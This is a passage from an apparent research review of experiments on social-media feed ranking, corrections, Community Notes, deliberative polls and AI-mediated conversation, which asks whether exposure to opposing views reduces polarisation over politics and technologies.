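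Bail and colleagues also report a much larger shift, 0.60 points, among Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly. They say that the effect increased with compliance, but their method almost guarantees this, because it takes the average effect on everyone who received the offer, 0.12 points, and attributes all of it to the people who complied. Of the 316 Republicans who received the offer, 121 answered some of the questions correctly, and 0.12 divided by 121/316 is 0.31, the published estimate for them. Only 53 answered every question correctly, so the same method gives a larger number. Each estimate attributes the whole effect to a different set of people, so they can't both be right, and the 0.12 is the safer figure.

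### Offering a subscription to opposing news

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tried a gentler approach. In February and March 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. At the end, a random third were offered up to four liberal news outlets to follow, such as MSNBC and the *New York Times*. Another third were offered conservative ones, such as Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, and the rest were offered none. Nobody was paid to accept, but about half of those offered outlets followed at least one. About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey.

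Levy found that people offered subscriptions to opposing outlets ended up slightly less hostile to the other party than people offered subscriptions to outlets from their own side. When they rated both parties out of 100, the gap between their two ratings was 0.58 points smaller. If the offer affected only those who subscribed, it narrowed their gap by 0.96 points. On a broader index of feelings, the two groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations. Levy found no effect on political opinions.

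The 0.58-degree difference could mean that opposing news reduced hostility, that friendly news increased it, or both. Comparison with the group that received no offer points to the first explanation, but members of that group were more likely to complete the second survey, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Levy also used a browser extension to record what 1,835 participants saw. Facebook showed people fewer posts from the outlet they had subscribed to if it was an opposing outlet than if it was a like-minded one. The algorithm therefore caused part of the narrowing in what people saw.

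### Showing people less from their own side

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 American Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election. The researchers worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, which could not block their results. For a random half of the participants, Facebook demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, including non-political posts.

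| Source of posts in the feed | Normal feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The change had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, which included feelings about the parties, opinions on issues and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. Levy's effect of 0.03 is below that limit, but an effect of that size would probably have shown up, because the sample was large enough to detect a change of 0.019 in affective polarisation before they weighted it to represent Facebook users.

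Participants saw fewer like-minded posts, but partly compensated by being more likely to like, share or comment on the ones they did see.

### Demoting hostile posts

Two later trials changed the kind of post people saw, whichever side it came from. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. After a three-day baseline, the extension altered the feeds for a week.

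In one experiment, researchers moved hostile posts far down participants' feeds, so they saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale. In a parallel experiment, participants saw about 11 extra hostile posts a day from people who shared their politics, and rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from almost zero to four degrees.

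The second experiment comes closest to recreating what people fear about echo chambers, because it showed people more posts in which their own side attacked the other. Piccardi and colleagues also asked participants about their emotions while they were scrolling. The added hostile posts made them angrier and sadder, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer trial with 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, participants had either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

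- more news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum
- compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts first
- the same, but with insults and outrage further down
- political posts that broke stereotypes, such as a liberal defending a conservative position
- political posts that a language model expected both parties to value

Across all five versions, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, and an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Only the version that added news and the one that demoted insults had significant effects on their own. The gap shrank partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence didn't change significantly, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

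Stray and colleagues point out that 1.5 degrees would reverse about two and a half years of rising polarisation. Such comparisons depend heavily on the benchmark. Levy gives two estimates of how much the same gap grew between 1996 and 2016, depending on which survey respondents are included. A change of 1.5 degrees equals about three years' growth on one estimate and about eight years' on the other.

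### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Change to the feed | Length | Opinions | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Bot reposting the other side | 1 month | Republicans moved away from the other side by 0.12 points out of 7 | Not a main outcome |
| Levy | Offer of opposing news outlets | 2 months | No effect | Gap 0.58 degrees smaller |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
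| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer hostile posts | 1 week | Not a main outcome | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Not a main outcome | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

Some of the disagreement between the studies disappears when opinions and feelings are considered separately. Bail and colleagues found that opinions moved further apart, while Levy found that feelings improved and opinions did not change. The same person could become more firmly conservative and also dislike Democrats a little less.

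The messengers also differed. In *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy*, Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2023) note that Levy used news outlets, while Bail and colleagues used opinion leaders. A politician's post often attacks the reader's party, whereas a news story may only have an unfamiliar slant. Adding news was also one of the two changes that worked on their own for Stray and colleagues. But this explanation is plausible rather than established, because the bots also reposted some media organisations and none of these trials changed the messenger while keeping the message the same.

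Levy's participants knew which outlets they were choosing. "I didn't force anyone to read anything," Levy told the American Economic Association. The people who followed the bots agreed to do so for money without knowing what they would see, and might have resented it. Self-selection can't explain Levy's 0.58 degrees, since that figure includes everyone who was offered the outlets, whether or not they accepted. Contact can also help when it isn't voluntary, because most people in the trial by Piccardi and colleagues didn't notice that their feeds had changed.

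The amount of political content varied widely between the studies. The bots posted 24 political messages a day. In the Facebook trial, the figures imply that users saw about 16 more posts a day from opposing sources, but only about 7% of what a typical user saw was political. That would be roughly one extra political post a day, and the rest may have been personal posts from friends and relatives with opposing views. The trial hardly changed the tone of the feed either. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, compared with the 91% cut in hostile posts on X, although the two studies defined hostility differently. If hostility is what drives people apart, it isn't surprising that the Facebook change had so little effect.

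Trial length doesn't explain much, since the shortest trial had the largest effect on feelings. But its final survey came only a day after the altered feed ended, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards. The six-month trial suggests that a small effect can last as long as the new ranking stays in place.

None of these results looks like simple averaging, in which people move towards the other side as they hear more from it. The Republicans who followed the liberal bot behaved more as the repulsion and biased assimilation models predict. Levy's null result for opinions fits bounded confidence, where people ignore views far from their own, but it could also mean that participants didn't read enough of the news to change their minds.

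### What a null result can show about years of segregation

The Facebook trial is good evidence that cutting like-minded content by a third for three months does not quickly make people less polarised. According to Stray and colleagues, related experiments on Facebook and Instagram that limited reshares or restored chronological feeds also had no effect on polarisation. These experiments are much weaker evidence about whether years of hearing mostly from one side polarised people.

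One reason is that removing a cause may not undo its effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. According to Nature Asia, 4,965 people took part. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' opinions more conservative, but switching the other way had little effect.

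This is probably because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. It promoted conservative posts, and users began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so their feeds stayed different. The algorithm would have looked harmless in a study that only tested turning it off. For ethical reasons, the Facebook trial only tested removing like-minded content, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that adding it might have had a larger effect.

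Facebook is also only one of the places where people hear about politics. If it supplies a tenth of someone's political information, cutting the like-minded share of their feed from 54% to 36% lowers the like-minded share of all their political information by less than two percentage points. And the trial changed only the participants' feeds, so their friends and relatives presumably went on saying what they had always said.

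Small effects could also add up. If segregation increased polarisation by 0.015 standard deviations every three months, which is slightly less than the trial could reliably detect, it would add 0.6 standard deviations over ten years. This assumes the effect never levels off, which is probably too pessimistic, but three months is too short to tell. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that people who had joined Facebook more recently responded differently. That is a useful check, but even a new user may have spent decades among like-minded friends.

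### What people lose by sharing both sides

In most of these trials, the researchers or the platform supplied the opposing posts. Without them, somebody has to share material from both sides, and that may cost them an audience. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2018), in *Political Discourse on Social Media*, studied ten sets of Twitter data, the largest of which held more than 2.5 billion tweets from about 677,000 politically active users. They scored each user by the news sites they linked to:

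$$p(u) = \frac{\text{sum of the leanings of the sites in the user's tweets}}{\text{number of such tweets}}$$

A site's leaning is the proportion of its Facebook audience who call themselves conservative, from 0 to 1. Someone who shares three articles from a site at 0.2 and one from a site at 0.8 has an average score of 0.35. Users near 0 or 1 count as partisan and those in between as bipartisan. The cut-off can vary, but if partisans are those within 0.3 of either end, the user at 0.35 is bipartisan.

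Garimella and colleagues found that bipartisan users, who share content from both sides, were less central in the network and that their posts received less engagement. They call this the "price of bipartisanship". "Gatekeepers", who follow sources from both sides but share content from only one, were more central than average, so reading the other side's posts doesn't seem to carry the same disadvantage as sharing them.

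The study shows a correlation, so posting content from both sides may not cause users to be less popular. Partisans may post more often or write more entertainingly, and people who want a large following may learn to pick a side. A liberal who posts Fox News stories only to mock them could also score as bipartisan, as could someone who only shares articles from a centrist newspaper. Still, if posting from both sides causes even part of the difference in popularity, users have a reason not to create the cross-group ties that might reduce polarisation.

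### Testing changes on simulated users

Field trials leave most of the network unchanged, but a simulation can change the platform for everyone. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform on which 500 language-model agents posted, reposted and followed each other. Each agent had a profile based on a real respondent to an American election survey. Its timeline showed ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from accounts it didn't.

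The agents quickly separated by party. The average E-I index was −0.84, which means that only about 8% of follows crossed between groups. The top tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers than others. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes:

| Change | Follows across groups | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | No improvement | Attention much more equal, but partisans gained influence |
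| Show popular posts less | No measurable change | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Show more from the other party | Little change | Little change |
| Promote empathetic, reasoned posts | Rose to about 13% | Partisans lost influence, but attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Agents followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Little change |

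Even the best result for follows, an E-I index of −0.74, was no better than one of the five runs of the unaltered platform. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problem may lie in the basic design, because people discover others through reposts, and they repost what fits their politics. The simulation recorded who followed whom, so it can't show whether any of the changes would have altered opinions or feelings.

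Larooij and Törnberg treat the results as upper bounds, since a real platform would make milder changes. But the results are upper bounds only if the agents respond to posts as people do. A language model given a Republican profile may reproduce a stereotype and not follow a Democrat who also likes fishing, when a real Republican might follow them. The results were similar with two other language models, which is some reassurance, but models trained on similar text could share the same stereotypes. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point and describe the agents as black boxes.

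In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) make a rare comparison between LLM agents and people. They showed real tweets to 13,835 agents and tested ways to increase interest in news. Adding news posts to the feeds increased the agents' engagement with news, and a comparable human experiment had increased news viewing. The two effects were similar in size relative to the amount of news added.

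That is encouraging, but the check covered interest in news, not polarisation. It also didn't cover the largest effect, which came from moving two news posts to the top of the feed and raised news from 1.1% to 40.8% of the agents' actions. A language model processes all 40 posts in a feed at once, while a person scrolls, gets bored and stops, so a post's position could matter to them for different reasons. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that agents vary less than people. This could be a serious problem for simulating hostile disputes, where a few very active users often write much of the abuse.

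The trial by Stray and colleagues allows a rough comparison between the simulation and real people. One of the trial's rankings promoted constructive posts, using the same family of classifiers as the most successful change in the simulation. This ranking did not significantly reduce affective polarisation, but a version that also demoted insults and outrage did. The trial measured feelings and the simulation measured follows, so this doesn't show that the simulation was wrong. It does suggest that success in a simulation is more useful for choosing what to test next than for predicting what will work.

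### Would the results carry over to a technology?

The effect of demoting hostile posts is the most likely to carry over to disputes about technology, at least where a dispute has produced two groups that dislike each other. Pro-AI and anti-AI communities on Reddit fit that description, as did the two camps in Italy's argument about COVID-19 vaccines. Many other technologies haven't divided people into groups like political parties. Someone who avoids GM food may have no name for people who share that view and no strong feelings about people who don't, so a better feed would have little dislike to reduce.

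Opinions may be easier to change than party loyalties. Most Americans have long-standing party loyalties, but few have settled views on a new gene-editing method. In the X experiment, opinions on current issues changed while partisanship didn't, and the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities take longer to shift. But opinions that change easily don't necessarily converge. When Kahan and colleagues gave people balanced information about nanotechnology, which most knew little about, the opinions of those with different values moved in opposite directions.

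Who posts the message may matter even more for new technologies than in party politics. Adding a biotechnology company's posts to a sceptic's feed resembles using the bots that reposted politicians, since the sceptic may see the company as an interested party, while adding a local newspaper's posts is closer to Levy's subscriptions. An organic farmer who likes a gene-edited crop might persuade people whom a company couldn't, and so might an AI researcher who warns about AI. Among the political trials, the feed with stereotype-breaking posts comes closest to testing this idea. Its effect on polarisation was not significant on its own, and its users reported worse experiences than the control group.

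A general change to the feed would probably do very little, because posts about any one technology are rare. If politics makes up 7% of a typical Facebook feed, GM crops must make up a tiny fraction of that feed. Researchers would have to target posts on the subject, or recruit people who already see many of them. They would also have to decide what to do about people in the middle. American parties are large and similar in size, whereas a dispute over a technology may involve two small camps and a large public that hardly thinks about it. Giving both camps equal space in everyone's feed would introduce many people to a dispute they had never heard of. In models of complex contagion, it could also expose people to a negative story from enough extra sources for the story to spread outside its original group.

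The findings about politics apply more directly when opinions on a technology follow party lines. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious, so reducing hostility between the parties might also make each more willing to listen to the other on AI. It would not help much with disputes within a party.

Claims about a technology can be right or wrong, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. In these trials, a smaller gap between Democrats and Republicans counts as success, whichever side moves. A smaller gap over a vaccine could mean that sceptics had dropped a false fear or that supporters had started to believe it. If the vaccine did have a dangerous side effect, the supporters would need to change their minds. A trial about a technology would therefore have to measure what people know as well as how far apart their views are. The political results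 suggest that knowledge won't improve automatically, since even the feed with added news in the trial by Stray and colleagues produced no significant gain in news knowledge.

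## Do corrections and conversations across groups change minds about a technology?

Most people who read a correction end up with more accurate beliefs, at least for a while. But a correction can persuade everyone who reads it and still fail if the people who believe the false story never see it. People who disagree may also never talk to each other, and when they do, those who learn more about a technology sometimes trust it less.

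### Do corrections reach closed groups?

Very few people who mainly follow conspiracy pages seem to respond to corrections. In *Debunking in a world of tribes*, Zollo, Bessi and colleagues (2017) studied 50,220 posts made between 2010 and 2014 by 66 American Facebook pages that tried to debunk conspiracy theories. As in their Italian study, committed users gave nearly all their likes to either science pages or conspiracy pages. The conspiracy pages promoted stories about vaccines causing autism and about chemtrails, among other things.

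Science users left 67% of the likes and 52% of the comments on the debunking posts, compared with 6.5% and 3.9% for conspiracy users. Of 9.8 million committed conspiracy users, only 117,736, or 1.2%, ever commented on a debunking post. Zollo and colleagues conclude that conspiracy users mostly ignore corrections. However, as in other studies of likes and comments, they could see who responded to the posts but not who read them.

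The few conspiracy users who commented on a debunking post later liked and commented on conspiracy posts more often than before. Users who had never commented on a debunking post were 1.76 times as likely to stop interacting with conspiracy pages. This is weak evidence that corrections strengthen people's commitment. A person who stays active for four years has far more chances to find a debunking post than one who leaves after a week, so the people who comment on such posts will tend to be long-term users even if the posts have no effect. These users also commented more in general, and may have started arguing with debunkers because they were already becoming more involved.

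Most comments on the debunking posts were negative, whoever wrote them. As in the Italian study, negativity here describes the commenters' mood, so it doesn't show that they rejected the corrections.

### Do corrections backfire?

In a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had not possessed weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. Researchers call this a backfire effect, and such effects now look rare. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire on any, although they had chosen issues where it seemed likely. Nyhan (2021), in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, argues that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general the original finding was.

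A correction that repeats a myth might also backfire if people later remember the myth but forget that it was false. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier experiment that found this effect with vaccines. The researchers added a version that labelled the myths as myths but gave no facts, which should have been especially likely to backfire. They measured beliefs before the correction, straight after it and a week later, and did not reproduce the effect.

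These results count against Nguyen's warning that exposure can strengthen an echo chamber, at least as a general rule. But participants in such experiments usually read a correction by themselves, from a source they haven't been taught to distrust, so the experiments didn't recreate the groups Nguyen had in mind.

Researchers disagree about how well corrections work on scientific subjects. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) combined 205 results from about 61,000 people and found that corrections were on average unsuccessful. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) rejects that conclusion, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) have published a reply. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological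 Association, is closer to Butler and colleagues' view. It concludes that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong.

How effective a correction looks can depend on what it is compared with. *Bypassing misinformation without confrontation improves policy support as much as correcting it* reports an experiment that divided 772 Americans into four groups. Three groups read a false claim that GM crops make tumours grow faster. One of these then read a correction, and another read a positive message about GM crops helping bees, which didn't mention tumours. The researchers call the second approach "bypassing".

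| What people read | Believed the tumour claim | Support for restricting GM foods |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 59% | 3.08 |
| False claim only | 76% | 3.58 |
| False claim and correction | 56% | 3.29 |
| False claim and message about bees | 81% | 3.27 |

The correction cut belief in the false claim by 20 points compared with reading the claim alone. Compared with never having read the claim, it cut belief by only three points, which could be chance. The correction reversed the effect of the false claim but did little or nothing to reduce the suspicion that many people already had.

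The message about bees reduced support for restrictions as much as the correction did, although four in five people who read it still believed GM crops made tumours grow. If researchers had measured only support for restrictions, the two messages would have looked equally successful. A company could use the same method to distract people from a true warning.

### What onlookers learn from an argument

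Most people who read an argument online take no part in it, and they may learn from it even if neither side changes its mind. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* includes an experiment in which people read a made-up social media discussion where someone attacked the safety of GM food. Those who also saw a polite rebuttal were about half a standard deviation more willing to buy GM food than those who saw no rebuttal, and the two groups' attitudes differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A hostile rebuttal increased willingness to buy GM food as much as a polite one.

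So hostile ties between camps may still be useful. An angry reply to a vaccine sceptic could inform hundreds of undecided readers, even if it makes the sceptic dislike vaccine supporters more. The experiment measured only the readers, so it doesn't show how an argument affects the two people having it.

People also believe corrections that are wrong. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* reports experiments in the UK, Germany and Italy in which people believed a story less when ordinary users' comments called it false, whether the story was true or false. A closed group that wrongly "corrects" every report of a vaccine's safety, or every report of its side effects, could mislead outsiders who read its comments.

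Corrections can also lose some of their effect when people see misinformation afterwards. Craig and Vijaykumar (2023), in *One Dose Is Not Enough*, showed people the World Health Organization's infographics about COVID-19 myths. People then rated the myths as less truthful and were less willing to share them, but the benefit shrank when they saw misinformation shortly afterwards in the same session. Members of a closed group would probably see more misinformation as soon as they went back to their feed.

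### How Community Notes chooses a correction

X's Community Notes system is designed to find corrections that people on both sides will accept. Users write short notes about misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

X doesn't ask raters about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, using a model that predicts the rating user $u$ will give note $n$:

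$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall rating level, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is, whatever the rater's viewpoint. The rater's viewpoint is $f_u$ and the note's is $f_n$. Their product is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for the support a note gets just for taking a rater's side. The system chooses the values that best predict the ratings, and it publishes a note only if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

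Suppose that the overall level is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoints are 1 for left-wing raters and −1 for right-wing ones. Two notes each get 100 ratings, 80 of them from the left:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 100% | 80% |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 0% | 80% |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note's viewpoint, $f_n$ | 0.5 | 0 |
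| Note's helpfulness, $i_n$ | 0.2 | 0.5 |

An ordinary vote would score the notes equally. The model predicts the left's ratings of note A as 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and the right's as 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0, so it attributes most of the note's popularity to politics. Only note B passes the threshold.

The example leaves out a penalty that keeps a note's score low when it has only a handful of ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the penalty works as if every note started with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. After $n$ real ratings, note B's score is about $0.5 \times n/(n+9)$, so it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. A note with support from both sides can therefore stay hidden because too few people have rated it. The full system has several other checks.

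The rule tests for agreement, not accuracy, so it would hide a true note that one side refuses to accept and could publish a false one that both sides like. Raters may also feel pressure to follow the majority. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that people who mark a note as helpful can receive negative feedback if the system later classes it as unhelpful.

### Which technology notes get published?

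Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published 10.9% of notes overall, 21.7% of those about AI and technology, and 9.0% of those about COVID-19 and vaccines. Many of the AI and technology notes may simply identify a picture as AI-generated, which people can agree on whatever they think of AI. The researchers sorted notes by keyword, so they can't separate these from arguments about AI's risks.

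Andreou and Sirivianos's main finding is that raters disagree along at least two lines, while X's model represents only one. The first line is left against right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies, partly because notes about vaccines and the war in Ukraine were furthest from the middle on it. A second measure of raters' viewpoints, learned from other subjects, also helped to predict their ratings of notes on vaccines and Ukraine, so the second line doesn't come only from those two topics.

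Among Community Notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division along a second line of disagreement, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But the result suggests a serious limit for vaccine disputes, where a good correction may get support from both left and right and still divide people who trust health agencies from people who don't. Distrust within the closed groups that most need a correction may keep it from being published.

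### What happens after a note appears

Community Notes published on X reduce sharing, but they often come late. Using 2023 data, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* that a note cut later reposts by 46.1%, but reposts over the whole life of a post by only 11.6%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared. This delay may explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no significant drop in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced the system.

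The repost patterns that Slaughter and colleagues studied suggest that notes had less effect on people who received a post directly from its author than on people who received it through reposts. Direct recipients are more likely to be the author's followers, so notes may do more to stop a story leaving a closed group than to change minds inside it. Stopping that spread would still be useful if stories leave closed groups as they did in Törnberg's simulations.

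X users were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose note stayed private, according to the University of Rochester, but notes may not change their later behaviour. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared. It compared corrected users with users who wrote similar posts whose notes X had not published. After a first correction, the number of original posts changed by −0.1%, with a plausible range of about −2.7% to 2.6%.

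After being corrected, the quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material increased their posting by 10.2%. Their misleading posts also seemed to increase, by 8.3%, though the evidence for this is weaker. Chuai and colleagues measured posting, not belief, so these people may have been defending themselves, enjoying the attention or trying to win back an audience. This looks more like backfire than anything in the experiments on beliefs, and it happened among the people whose behaviour corrections most need to change.

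### Can mixed groups read evidence more accurately?

In *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends* (2018), Guilbeault, Becker and Centola showed people a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and asked them to predict future ice levels. The long-term trend was down, but the last few points could make it look as if the ice was recovering. About 40% of conservatives and 26% of liberals got the direction wrong at first.

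Some participants then saw the average answer of four others in a politically mixed network, without learning anyone's politics, and could revise their own. Afterwards, nearly nine in ten people on both sides correctly identified the direction of the sea ice trend, and the gap between the parties had disappeared. Most of this benefit was lost when the screen also showed the two parties' logos, which reminded people that the question was political.

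Participants only exchanged numbers, so the experiment doesn't show what an argument about climate change would have done. It also helped that most people on both sides started with the right answer. In the averaging models, if most people started out wrong, they would pull the others towards the mistake.

A later experiment by Becker, Porter and Centola, *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (2019), complicates the case for mixing groups. People exchanged estimates about political facts only with members of their own party, yet both parties' estimates became more accurate and moved closer together. Even in a segregated network, people can correct their mistakes when they are estimating a number and not defending a side.

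### What happens when people study a technology together?

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. For *America in One Room* in September 2021, researchers at Stanford University asked 962 Americans to discuss climate and energy online. Participants' support for a new generation of nuclear plants rose.

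South Korea used a similar method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. At the start, about 37% of participants wanted to finish them, 28% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. After a month of study and discussion, 59.5% voted to finish and 40.5% to stop. Both sides grew because undecided participants made up their minds. Although most participants voted to finish these reactors, 53% wanted the country to use less nuclear power in future.

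In Britain, discussion made people more doubtful about GM crops. The government sponsored a national debate called *GM Nation?* in 2003, with hundreds of local meetings and about 37,000 completed questionnaires. Most of the people who filled in a questionnaire opposed GM crops, but many had taken part because they already felt strongly. The organisers also recruited 77 people who had no particular involvement in the issue. These people met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out more, then met again. They became more willing to accept some possible benefits, such as new medicines, but their overall concern about the risks grew stronger.

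The direction in which people's views moved is not a good reason to call the South Korean result a success and the British one a failure. In 2003 it was uncertain how GM crops would affect wildlife and who would profit from them, and a person who learned about both could reasonably become more cautious. Seventy-seven people, with no comparison group, are also too few to show that discussion itself caused the change.

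Discussing AI seems to have made people slightly more positive about it. In 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, more of them thought AI had a positive impact. Meta, which develops AI, paid for the forum and chose the subject. Participants mostly discussed how chatbots should behave, and a forum about unemployment or human extinction might have moved opinion the other way.

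### AI as a go-between

AI can also suggest what people could say to each other. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, tested whether these suggestions affect who people choose to talk to. They put 711 Americans into small online chat groups to discuss divisive political subjects for four three-minute rounds. Between rounds, people could move to another group or start a new one.

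Some participants got no help. In other sessions, a language model suggested messages that either firmly defended the participant's view or expressed it while acknowledging what others in the group thought. The researchers measured segregation by the correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, between the opinions of people in the same group.

The correlation fell by 0.135 over the session with the second kind of help, but stayed level or rose slightly without help. The assertive suggestions didn't significantly change the correlation, but they moved the groups' average opinions further apart. An AI assistant that helps each user argue their own case could therefore unintentionally separate people.

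Only 6.4% of participants changed their opinions even once, so groups became more mixed mainly because people with different views stayed together or joined each other. This reduces segregation but leaves opinion polarisation almost unchanged. Similarly, Huq and colleagues cite work by Argyle and colleagues in which AI rephrasing improved political conversations without consistently shifting people's policy positions.

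The AI wrote 37% of the messages in the sessions with considerate suggestions, and people sent nearly all of these unchanged. The groups may have stayed together partly because the AI was writing polite replies to its own messages, but participants' own messages also became more positive. A written instruction to acknowledge other people's points did not reduce segregation, which suggests that people needed help with the wording. The researchers tested the instruction in May 2026, months after the other versions, so differences between the two sets of participants could explain part of the difference in results.

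*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) describes an experiment. The researchers asked 66 European experts to list arguments for and against using AI in healthcare, then built a bot that joined groups of four or five people in Britain as they discussed the topic. The bot compared each group's discussion with the experts' list and raised a missing argument after two, five and eight minutes. A group worried about biased software, for example, might hear that AI could be more reliable than a tired doctor.

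In the first trial, with 1,786 people, groups without the bot made 14.7 different arguments on average in ten minutes, and groups with it made 16.2. In the second, with 2,611 people, the average was 15.4 without the bot, 17.4 when it appeared as a moderator and 16.6 when it appeared as an AI moderator. These counts leave out the bot's own messages. Telling people that the moderator was an AI made no significant difference.

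People in several versions felt that the discussion represented participants' views less well when the bot took part. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's remarks sometimes interrupted the conversation, and that a list of expert arguments may leave out unusual opinions. They didn't test whether anyone became more or less favourable to AI in healthcare. A participant could mention an argument without accepting it, and could raise the count by explaining why the bot was wrong.

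### Can AI talk people out of a false belief?

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. Some then spent about eight minutes discussing it with a language model instructed to persuade them it was wrong. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

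People who give a detailed reason for believing a story usually get a general reply, if any, but the AI could answer that particular reason. *Just the facts* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, varied the model's instructions and found that the conversations stopped persuading people when the model could not use facts. This suggests that believers are not immune to evidence.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told a model to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. A company or campaign group could use such a model to spread false reassurance or false alarm about a technology.

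Talking to an AI may not persuade people more than a good leaflet does, either. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested short chatbot conversations on 930 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine, which protects against several cancers. The conversations raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with no message, but no more than official health material did. The chatbots' effect had faded after 15 days, while the effect of the official material lasted at least 45 days.

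### Do the people who take part resemble those who don't?

These studies mostly involve people who have agreed to listen. Participants in the conspiracy study held false beliefs, sometimes strongly, but they accepted money to discuss them with an AI. Someone in an anti-vaccine forum who thinks survey companies work for drug manufacturers would probably not sign up. The problem is worse when the technology is AI, because members of an anti-AI community would be especially unlikely to trust a language model defending it.

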